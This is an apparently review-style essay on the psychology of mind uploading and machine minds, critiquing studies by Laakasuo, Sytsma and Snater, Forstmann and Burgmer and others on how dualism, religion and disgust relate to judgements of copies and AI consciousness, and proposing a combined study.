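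Participants rate statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion" and "The scientist should be punished for what he did". The researchers average the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 people. The researchers had few firm expectations and measured many traits to see which were associated with approval. The table shows how much approval changed for each extra point on three seven-point scales, with the other traits in the analysis held constant. The pilot study measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed.

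| Study | People | Interest in science fiction | Purity | Sexual disgust | Variation in approval explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, US, online | 268 | +0.10 | −0.25 | Not reported | 20% |
| 1, Finnish library | 160 | +0.24 | −0.27 | Not measured | 31% |
| 2, Finnish library | 221 | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 32% |
| 3, Finnish students, online | 303 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 9% |

The last column gives the share explained by all the traits in each analysis together, including some that the table omits.

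Suppose two library visitors in Study 2 differ only in their interest in science fiction, which one rates at 6 and the other at 2. The analysis predicts that the first will rate their approval of the scientist about 1.2 points higher, a substantial difference on a seven-point scale.

Purity here is a moral concern with sanctity and degradation. People score highly if, for example, they think chastity is an important virtue. The sexual disgust scale measures how disgusting people would find events such as hearing two strangers having sex. Disgust at possible exposure to infection, such as stepping in dog dirt, had no clear link with approval.

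Older people approved less of mind uploading. In the American pilot and in Study 2, approval was about 0.8 points lower among people 40 years older, but this gap shrank once the researchers accounted for moral views and interest in science fiction. Religious Americans disapproved more, even after the same adjustments. Religious Finns also disapproved more in Study 1, but only because they cared more about purity and authority.

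#### A computer, an android or a chimpanzee

Study 1 also varied whether the scientist woke up in a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain after the mind transfer. The researchers expected readers to be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because both are more like people. The destination made no significant difference, and Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that readers were judging the transfer itself.

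With about 40 people for each destination, the study could not have ruled out more modest effects. If the true difference between two of the destinations were half a standard deviation, groups of this size would miss it about two times in five. A very large effect is unlikely, though, which is striking when one of the destinations is a chimpanzee. (Replacing flesh with hardware also made almost no difference to whether Sytsma and Snater's participants called a copy conscious.)

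#### Disgust without a disgusting story

The link with purity appeared in all four samples, and the link with sexual disgust appeared in both samples for which the researchers report it. The explanation for these links is less clear. Readers did not find the scientist's actions very disgusting, rating them between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7 on average. Replacing the injection with a capsule in Study 2 hardly changed those ratings.

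Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who are sensitive to sexual disgust may object to treating a mind or soul as an object. They also conclude that people's natural dualism affects how they judge new technologies. But none of their scales measured whether participants believed the mind is separate from the body. A physicalist could condemn the scientist out of a strong concern for purity and a dislike of tampering with human nature, and a dualist who loves science fiction could applaud him.

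### Whether readers saw a suicide

Study 2 measured death anxiety with items such as "I fear dying a painful death". Each extra point of death anxiety was associated with 0.15 points more approval of uploading, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They reasoned that people who fear death would be unlikely to favour something they saw as dying, so participants probably saw uploading as a way of extending life.

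The link with death anxiety is weak. When the researchers added purity, sexual disgust and other traits to the analysis, the estimate fell to 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.24. They measured death anxiety in only one of their four studies, so they never tested whether the link would reappear in a later sample. Several other links did not reappear, and the researchers dismissed those as probable false positives.

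Even a strong link between fear of death and approval of uploading would not show whether readers thought the man survived. A reader who is terrified of dying might sympathise with a man who tries anything to avoid it, even if she thinks he failed. The link would also show only that anxious readers approved more than calm ones, who could have seen the procedure as suicide.

The researchers based a second argument on attitudes to suicide. They report that people who condemned suicide approved more of the upload, which would be odd if those people thought uploading was suicide. However, the four statements used to measure these attitudes all favour accepting suicide, such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". According to the paper, higher scores meant greater approval of suicide. If so, the positive link means that people who *accepted* suicide approved more of the scientist.

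That would fit the idea that readers saw the upload as a kind of suicide, although tolerant people may simply accept both uploading and suicide. Perhaps the researchers reversed the scores and described them wrongly, in which case their interpretation could still be right. Either way, the link was no longer significant once they accounted for participants' moral concerns.

Study 2 also varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped. This made no difference to approval. But anyone who thinks that a person dies with their brain would consider him dead in both versions, so the comparison could not show whether death matters to readers. A better comparison would let his original brain survive. Laakasuo and colleagues avoided this because it would leave two people with a claim to be him.

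Half of the participants also read a description of how the scientist felt in the computer, which the researchers thought would make it obvious that he was still alive. The description did not affect approval either. Perhaps readers already took him to be alive, since every version says that he wakes up, or perhaps their moral judgment didn't depend on whether he was.

### Manipulative people and moral dilemmas

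Some writers on AI safety worry that ruthless people would be the first to upload themselves and would then use their new abilities against everyone else. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues tested whether ruthless people are especially keen on uploading in *The dark path to eternal life* (2021). Their 1,007 English-speaking participants completed a personality questionnaire, judged the scientist, and rated 12 dilemmas about harming one person to save others.

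The researchers had registered a prediction that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving. The link was weak and disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. In an analysis they label as exploratory, they then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for long-term gain, and found a more reliable link.

The simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. For psychopathy it was 0.15, too close to 0.18 to show that one trait matters more. Approval correlated more strongly with sexual disgust (−0.32) and with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several (0.26). The link with sexual disgust remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, though they measured conservatism with a single question.

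The paper says that these results substantiate the fear that antisocial people could be disproportionately likely to adopt uploading. But participants judged someone else's decision to upload, and did not say whether they would upload themselves or what they would do afterwards. Machiavellian participants were also more willing to approve of harming one person to save others, so they may just be slower to condemn things. A story about an unrelated controversial act, such as a scientist secretly editing his own genes, would help to test this. If Machiavellian participants excused the scientist to the same extent, their approval would have little to do with uploading.

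### Souls and lives that matter

Two years later, the group analysed unreported answers from the same 1,007 people. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall, Francis and colleagues, 2023) compared people with different beliefs about what happens to the "conscious personality" at death.

| Belief about the afterlife | People | Average approval (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The conscious personality ends at death | 298 | 4.58 |
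| Completely uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

All three groups differed significantly from one another, but even the believers' average rating was close to the midpoint of the scale, between approval and condemnation.

Participants also rated statements about whether their lives mattered, such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Those who felt more strongly that their lives mattered approved less, with a correlation of −0.19. This held among people who believed in an afterlife, those who did not and those who were uncertain. Approval was therefore lowest among believers who also felt that their lives mattered a great deal. The paper reports that the link was steepest among the uncertain, but its confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the slopes may not really differ.

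An unbeliever might welcome uploading because, if death is the end, it may be the only way to survive. The paper cites an experiment by Kenneth Vail and colleagues in which reading about medical life extension reduced atheists' fear of death, while reading about a supernatural afterlife did not.

Believers' disapproval is more puzzling, because not needing a technology isn't a reason to condemn it. As the paper points out, people with good eyesight don't disapprove of glasses. It suggests that believers may object to humans taking over a decision that belongs to God, and that readers may see the upload as a kind of suicide, which the group had argued against in 2018.

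People who believe that a conscious personality can outlive its body approved of uploading the least, which counts against a simple account of how dualism affects attitudes to it. These people already accept that a mind can exist without a living brain, so on that account uploading should seem more possible to them, and therefore more acceptable. Perhaps they think that the scientist's soul would go to heaven and leave an empty program behind, or that it would go into the computer and shouldn't. The researchers asked about approval, so their results don't show whether believers hold either view.

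### What the correlations can show

Laakasuo's group found the link with science fiction in two countries, both online and in person, so it is probably real. Its cause is less certain. Novels and films may make uploading seem familiar and harmless, or people who already like the idea of strange technologies may choose to read about them. Both may also result from something else, such as openness to new experiences, although Study 1 found no significant link between openness and approval.

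An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people stories about uploads and others stories about something else, then asking both groups about the scientist. Thornton's website could have done this with a control group. The 2018 research randomly varied only the destination, the state of the heart and the description of the scientist's feelings, none of which affected approval. The traits that did predict approval were all ones participants already had.

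Statistical adjustments are of limited help. The 2023 paper reports that a sense of mattering "fully mediated" the effects of having a purpose and of finding life comprehensible. But people who scored highly on one of these three scales tended to score highly on the others, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.62. When scales are this closely correlated, an analysis can show which one best predicts approval, but it can't show that purpose gives people a sense of mattering, which then makes them disapprove.

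The correlations are better suited to predicting who will object to uploading than who would want it. Science-fiction fans would probably object less than churchgoers, but they wouldn't necessarily buy the procedure.

### Whether approval can stand in for belief in survival

The 2018 paper uses people's approval of the scientist to suggest that the wish for immortality may be more widespread than anyone had imagined, and to conclude that readers did not see uploading as death. Both inferences assume that people approve of the scientist largely because they think he has gained a longer life.

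The story makes that assumption hard to test, because it says the scientist wakes up inside the computer. Readers who take this at face value all believe he survived, so their disagreements about whether he acted rightly must come from something else. A reader who thinks the thing in the computer is just a copy has no way to express this except through a question about whether the scientist should be punished, and she may well oppose punishment because she thinks he has suffered enough.

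Thornton asked about both identity and willingness, and her results suggest that the answers can differ. More people would upload if they were dying (38 per cent) than would accept surviving as a copy (28 per cent). These questions overlap only partly, however, because someone might expect the upload to be the original. Her published totals also don't show whether the people willing to upload were the ones who expected to survive.

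To test directly whether moral approval of uploading depends on believing that the person survives, a study could keep Moravec's procedure and change only the ending. In one version, the scientist wakes up in the computer. In the other, a program with his memories starts running and insists that it is him, but the story leaves open whether he is still alive. Participants would say whether he survived, whether they would do the same, and whether he did anything wrong. If approval depends on belief in survival, the second ending should lower both, and approval should fall mainly among people who think he died. But someone who believes that everyone has a right to end their own life could approve equally in both versions.

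## Whether belief in a separate mind leads people to deny minds to machines

People who think of the mind as separate from the body might seem bound to deny that a computer could have one. The copying studies appear to support this expectation, by way of the following argument:

1. Dualist leanings make people deny that a physical copy keeps the original's mind.
2. They have this effect because people with dualist leanings think that arranging matter does not produce a mind.
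3. A machine is arranged matter.
4. So dualist leanings make people deny that machines are conscious.

It is doubtful that dualism has much to do with how people judge copies. Participants could give Bert lower mental ratings because they distrust the duplicator, use "remember" strictly or think he is a different hamster. Even if dualism does lower the ratings, the argument depends on why. A participant may think that copying Jimmy's body produces no mind at all, or that it produces a mind other than Jimmy's.

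### A mind of its own

Carlos believes that every animal has a non-physical mind, which arrives when the animal's body is ready for it. He reads that scientists have copied Jimmy to make Bert. He thinks Jimmy's mind is still with Jimmy, so Bert can't have it, and he gives Bert low ratings for remembering the sister and fearing the intern. But Bert has a working hamster body, so Carlos expects a new mind to arrive in it. If a researcher asked him whether Bert would feel pain, he would answer "definitely yes".

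Carlos is a thorough dualist and would get a high intuitive dualism score. He agrees that copying matter doesn't produce Jimmy's mind, but he thinks the copy will reliably have some kind of mind. Many dualists presumably believe something similar about babies. A pregnant woman's body builds a baby out of what she eats, and the baby has a mind, though not hers. Anyone who thought no arrangement of matter comes with a mind would have to deny minds to babies too.

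We can't tell from the hamster ratings whether someone agrees with Carlos or thinks Bert feels nothing. But people like Carlos may exist, since Sytsma and Snater's participants were more willing to call an exact physical duplicate conscious than to say it had memories of past events.

*Religious People Shouldn't Deny AI Consciousness*, a blog post whose author rejects materialism, distinguishes whether an AI's physical system is itself a mind from whether it gives rise to one. The post points out that people who believe in immaterial souls must say that a computer, as arranged matter, is not a mind, but they must say the same of a human body and still think that people have minds. Besides Chalmers, the post mentions Brian Cutter, a philosopher and Catholic who believes in souls and has defended the hypothesis that AI systems could have them.

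The argument needs a further premise about which arrangements of matter get minds. Fischer and Sytsma used one when they predicted how religious people would judge copies. They reasoned that because religious people tend to believe that experience happens in the soul and that God provides souls, these people should doubt that a being made by scientists has any experience. But a dualist need not believe that only God provides souls, and may think, for example, that a law of nature connects minds with brains.

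### Reasons to expect the opposite

Dualism could even make people more willing to attribute minds to machines. If a mind can exist without a body, it doesn't need living tissue. People who believe in ghosts or angels already accept minds without living tissue, so they have no obvious reason to require it in a computer. A physicalist who thinks the mind is the brain has a much better reason to deny that a computer has a mind, since a computer has no brain.

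This prediction is also uncertain, because someone may believe that minds can exist without bodies and still think that a mind would never inhabit a computer. For example, a person can believe in ghosts without thinking that they inhabit machines.

Essentialism about individuals gives a third prediction. Essentialists of this kind should resist uploads of particular people but have no special view about new artificial minds. An essentialist may doubt that an upload is Ruth, but this doubt doesn't arise for a newly designed AI system, because it isn't a copy of anyone. People also seemed to think that a teleported hamster's original molecules mattered, but a new system has no earlier matter to lose.

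But people also attribute hidden natures to whole kinds of things. Someone who thinks living things share an inner nature might say a machine can imitate a dog perfectly but never have a dog's feelings. They would reach the same conclusion about machines as the argument from dualism, without believing in a non-physical mind.

The table sets out what several beliefs imply if people apply them consistently.

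| Belief | Does a living duplicate have Ruth's memories? | Is an upload Ruth? | Could a new AI system be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has one soul, and only God makes souls | No | No | Only if God gives it a soul |
| A new non-physical mind joins any suitably organised system | No | No | Yes |
| The mind is the living brain | Yes | No | No |
| The mind is the way a system works | Yes | Depends on what identity requires | Yes |
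| Ruth has a hidden essence that copying leaves behind | Perhaps not | No | No prediction |

The first two beliefs are dualist and the next two are physicalist, but the beliefs in each pair have conflicting implications for AI. So knowing only that someone is a dualist tells us little about what they should think of machines. Dualists may still lean one way in practice, but finding out requires evidence.

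### What religious people say about copies

Two studies of copies also recorded how religious their participants were. Fischer and Sytsma found that people who took more part in organised religion were less inclined to call an exact physical copy conscious. The correlation was −0.23 across everyone who accepted that the copy matched the original, and −0.19 among those whose story used the word "duplicate". These correlations account for about 5 and 4 per cent of the variation, and Fischer and Sytsma call the influence of religious beliefs weak. The "duplicate" result was significant on a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .06.

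Sytsma and Snater had a much larger sample and also asked about androids. The table gives correlations between religiosity and some of their participants' ratings. A negative correlation means more religious people agreed less.

| The copy would... | Android (482 people) | Physical duplicate (404 people) |
|---|---|---|
| have free will | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| feel pain when injured | −0.12 | −0.07 |
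| deserve human rights | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| be conscious | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| have emotions | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| have memories of past events | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Only the correlation with the android's free will remained significant after correction. The correlations with consciousness and memory were close to zero for both copies. This is evidence against the idea that religious people locate consciousness in the soul. If they did, the warning about souls in the physical duplicate's story should have lowered their ratings more than other people's, but there is little sign that it did.

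The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Fischer and Sytsma's "duplicate" group had only 95 people, so their −0.19 is compatible with a true figure from about −0.4 to just above zero. Also, in their story "all is dark inside" the copy, which a religious reader could have taken as a hint that it had no soul.

Of the 50 correlations Sytsma and Snater calculated between religiosity and the ratings, 42 were negative, 21 for each copy. For the android, the exceptions were understanding English, replying sensibly in English, creativity and intelligence. More religious participants may have given very slightly lower ratings on most things other than cleverness. But the 25 ratings overlap a good deal, so they aren't 25 independent pieces of evidence, and more religious participants didn't generally mark the android down more than the living copy.

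#### Free will

The correlation with ratings of the android's free will remained significant after correction for all the demographic comparisons in the study, but it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation and depends somewhat on how one measures religion. People with a religious affiliation rated the android's free will at 4.24 on average, compared with 4.92 among people who reported no religion or called themselves atheists or agnostics. When Sytsma and Snater compared believers in God with atheists and agnostics, the averages were 4.26 and 4.75, and the difference was not significant.

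Believers who deny free will to the android seem to do so because they think a computer does what its program makes it do. If they thought that only a soul can choose freely, they should deny free will to the physical duplicate too, since they had just read that it would lack any soul the original had. But the correlation for the physical duplicate was only −0.05. Religious people may care more about whether a choice is programmed because many religions teach that God holds people responsible for their choices.

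This explanation is tentative. The difference between −0.18 and −0.05 is borderline significant, and free will is of interest only because it stood out among 25 ratings. If the explanation is right, the result concerns people's beliefs about what programs can do, and a secular person could hold the same beliefs.

### Measuring what people believe about minds

Taking part in a religion is a rough guide to belief in a separate mind. Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, asked about souls more directly. They asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion: whether it consists of physical stuff, whether physical stuff is necessary for it, whether physical stuff is sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world.

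People generally gave physicalist answers about digestion, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. Metzgar and colleagues conclude that physicalist and non-physicalist views of consciousness are both common.

This supports part of the argument from dualism, since people who believe in souls do seem to doubt that consciousness is physical. But it doesn't show that they would deny consciousness to a machine. Carlos would say that physical stuff is not sufficient for consciousness, because a mind also has to arrive, but he would expect one to arrive whenever the body was ready. And someone who thinks consciousness is as physical as digestion may still be sure that computers lack it. A computer can simulate a stomach in perfect detail without digesting any food, and she may think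 that it could simulate a brain without being conscious.

#### Eight views of the mind

Ten years after their hamster studies, Forstmann and Burgmer published *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, which presents a questionnaire that measures eight views about mind and matter separately. People rate their agreement with three statements for each view, from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages from 1,074 participants in four studies, with one shortened statement for each view.

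| View | What one of the statements claims | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Mind and body each affect the other | 5.00 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Mental states depend on physical states but don't reduce to them | 4.33 |
| Mystical monism | Everything is part of one ultimate reality | 4.31 |
| Neutral monism | A neutral substance underlies both mind and matter | 3.94 |
| Substance dualism | The mind can survive the body's death | 3.67 |
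| Reductive physicalism | The mind is nothing but the brain and its functions | 3.45 |
| Panpsychism | All physical things have some consciousness | 3.28 |
| Idealism | The physical world is a mental construct | 2.56 |

Participants on average leaned slightly against both substance dualism and reductive physicalism. They agreed most with interactionism, which Forstmann and Burgmer define as a form of dualism, and next most with a form of physicalism. In the first of the four studies, people who agreed more with one of these two views also tended to agree more with the other, with a correlation of 0.44. On a single scale from physicalism to dualism, rejecting one would have counted as accepting the other, and people who agreed with both might have scored in the middle, as though they had no firm view.

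Some of this may be due to the wording. Nadia, the thorough physicalist, could agree that mind and body affect each other, because worry upsets her stomach and lack of sleep makes her irritable. The average of 5.00 for interactionism is therefore poor evidence that people believe in a separate mind. The statements about substance dualism measure that belief better, and people agreed with them much less.

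Another difficulty is that every statement begins with "I believe that". People who tend to agree with whatever they read would raise all the correlations between views. This may be why idealism, the view that everything is mental, correlated positively (0.34) with reductive physicalism in the first study. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest instead that both views appeal to people who reject a division into two substances. A habit of agreeing can't explain the negative correlation (−0.30) between substance dualism and reductive physicalism, so participants did see some opposition between those two.

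The first study also found a correlation of 0.44 between substance dualism and panpsychism, which is its most relevant result for machines. Someone who believes that all physical things have some consciousness should be willing to attribute a little of it to a computer. People with dualist leanings were, if anything, more inclined to attribute consciousness to matter in general, the opposite of what the argument from dualism requires. Participants' habit of agreeing with statements may have inflated this correlation too. Panpsychism was also unpopular overall, and a panpsychist can think that every atom in a computer is faintly conscious without thinking that the computer has a mind of its own.

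The scale leaves out functionalism, the view that most directly implies that a computer could have a mind. Two of its three statements about reductive physicalism identify the mind with the brain, and anyone who accepts them literally should deny minds to anything without a brain. A researcher who used the scale to predict opinions about AI might therefore find that physicalists were the ones who doubted that machines could have minds.

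#### What the scale implies for the earlier results

Forstmann and Burgmer also asked participants in their first two studies about religion. Taking part in organised religion correlated with substance dualism at 0.31 and 0.27. Prayer and the importance of belief in daily life correlated more strongly, at 0.38 and 0.41. Fischer and Sytsma had based their prediction on a high correlation between religiosity and dualism, but they, like Sytsma and Snater, asked about participation.

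If religious participation affected judgements of copies only through dualism, its correlation with those judgements would be roughly 0.3 times dualism's own. To produce Fischer and Sytsma's −0.23, dualism would need a correlation of nearly −0.8 with calling a copy conscious, which is hard to believe. Unless their sample exaggerated the link, religion probably also influences these judgements in another way, perhaps through the belief that only God provides souls or a dislike of scientists who make people.

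The same calculation makes Sytsma and Snater's near-zero results less decisive. Even if dualism had a substantial correlation of −0.4 with calling the android conscious, religious participation would have a correlation of only −0.12. Their data can't rule that out, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.04. The calculation is crude, because it combines British samples with North American and international ones, but it shows that a poor measure of dualism could hide a substantial correlation.

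Students' hamster scores correlated only weakly with their choice among drawings of "body" and "mind" circles, but this is not much evidence against a dualist reading of the scores. When Forstmann and Burgmer compared the same drawings with the new scale, they found no significant correlation with substance dualism in their second study, and concluded that it is unclear which view the drawings measure. People may choose circles that are close together because they think mind and body are one thing, or because they think two separate things work closely together.

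### How much mind people attribute to machines

The share of people who think machines are conscious varies too much with the question asked to be a good test of the argument. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of people in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to tools like ChatGPT. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola says that only about 23 per cent of the public think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments with 3,455 people, found that participants on average rated even future systems indistinguishable from humans as about as conscious as an ant.

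Some of these results are consistent with each other. A person who rates ChatGPT just above zero counts towards the two-thirds, and if many people did so, the average rating would be close to an ant's. The two-thirds is harder to reconcile with the 23 per cent, since nobody can consistently think that ChatGPT is slightly conscious and that AI consciousness is impossible. People probably mean different things by "conscious", and many may not have had an opinion until a researcher asked for one.

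Scepticism about AI on this scale would not show that people are dualists. Someone may doubt that a machine is conscious because it has no soul, because it has no living cells, or because it learned to talk like a person from human writing. The argument from dualism holds only if people who believe in a separate mind are more likely than others to doubt that machines are conscious.

#### Machines that began as people

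People's reactions to different kinds of machine are more informative. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, ratings of consciousness rose when the story described the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain, when it had a physical body, when experts said it was conscious, and when participants had formed an emotional connection with it. They rose most when the system had gradually changed from a human into an AI while keeping its memories and other psychological traits. Opinions were most divided about the more advanced systems, which many people rated very low and others very high.

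The results suggest that at least some participants were unsure which machines were conscious and looked for clues. If people doubted machine consciousness because they thought no arrangement of matter could produce a mind, it should hardly matter to them whether engineers had designed the arrangement or copied it from a brain, and an expert's disagreement should not change their minds.

The gradual change is harder to interpret, because a dualist could also find it persuasive. If Ruth has a soul and no single step drives it out, she might still have it at the end. An essentialist could say the same about her inner nature. A physicalist might be persuaded by something like Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time. So the largest effect in these experiments doesn't favour any one account of what people believe, although it is evidence against the idea that most people will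 deny that anything made of hardware has a mind.

#### Moral concern for digital copies

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked members of the public how much moral concern they felt for eleven kinds of artificial being, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains received the most concern, with an average of 3.43 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*).

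People felt more concern for the digital brain copy than for any of the other systems. This is surprising if their doubts about copying minds carry over to machines, because the copy faces two objections, that copying loses the mind and that computers can't have one, while the objection about copying doesn't apply to an AI system designed from scratch. The word "exact" in the description may have reassured people that the copy had everything a mind needs.

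But moral concern doesn't require a belief in consciousness. People who thought the copy felt nothing might still object to someone deleting it, as they might object to someone burning a dead friend's letters. They may also have been concerned for the person whose brain was copied. An essentialist who denies that the copy is Ruth could have the same concerns, so the survey doesn't count against essentialism. The average also can't show whether people who believe in souls were less concerned than people who don't.

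### A study that would settle it

No published study seems to have measured dualism, judgements about copies and judgements about AI consciousness in the same people. Metzgar and colleagues measured belief in a soul but compared consciousness with digestion. Sytsma and Snater asked about copied people but measured religion instead of dualism. Combining the tasks would let researchers check each step of the argument.

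Participants would first say whether they agree with statements about what minds are. These could include the substance dualism statements from the Forstmann and Burgmer scale, along with new ones about functionalism and about whether only God or only living things can give rise to a mind. Some should be worded so that dualists would disagree with them, because people tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Participants would also say how much it would bother them to receive a perfect copy of a lost wedding ring, which would measure essentialism about individual things without mentioning minds.

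A week or two later, to reduce the pressure to be consistent, each would read about a living duplicate of Ruth, an upload of Ruth in an android body, or an android with the same abilities that engineers had designed from scratch. Everyone would say whether the being feels pain when something damages its body. Those who read about a copy would also say whether it would back away from a dog as Ruth does, whether it would feel her fear, and whether it is Ruth. None of the questions would include the word "remember".

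If the argument from dualism is right, dualists should be less willing than other people to say that any of the three feels pain, including the living duplicate. If most dualists are like Carlos, they should deny that the duplicate has Ruth's fear but agree that it feels pain. If dualists think minds don't need living tissue, they should be at least as willing as physicalists to say that the androids feel pain. People who would mind losing the original ring should resist calling either copy Ruth, but their answers about the newly designed android should match everyone else's.

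The study would need about 700 people to read about each being to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between the correlations for two of them. It should also measure openness to experience, the only trait that had a general effect on Sytsma and Snater's ratings, mainly those of the physical duplicate. More open people also scored slightly higher on substance dualism in one of the Forstmann and Burgmer studies, so openness could make dualists seem more willing to attribute minds to copies than they would be because of their dualism alone.

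Even then, a correlation would not show whether dualism makes people doubt that machines have minds. The influence could run the other way, since someone who has long conversations with a convincing chatbot might start to doubt that minds need souls. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, says that the public is increasingly ready to attribute sentience to AI systems, so opinions may be changing fast enough to track. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether those who began as dualists were slower to change their views of machines, or whether those who changed their views of machines then became less dualist.
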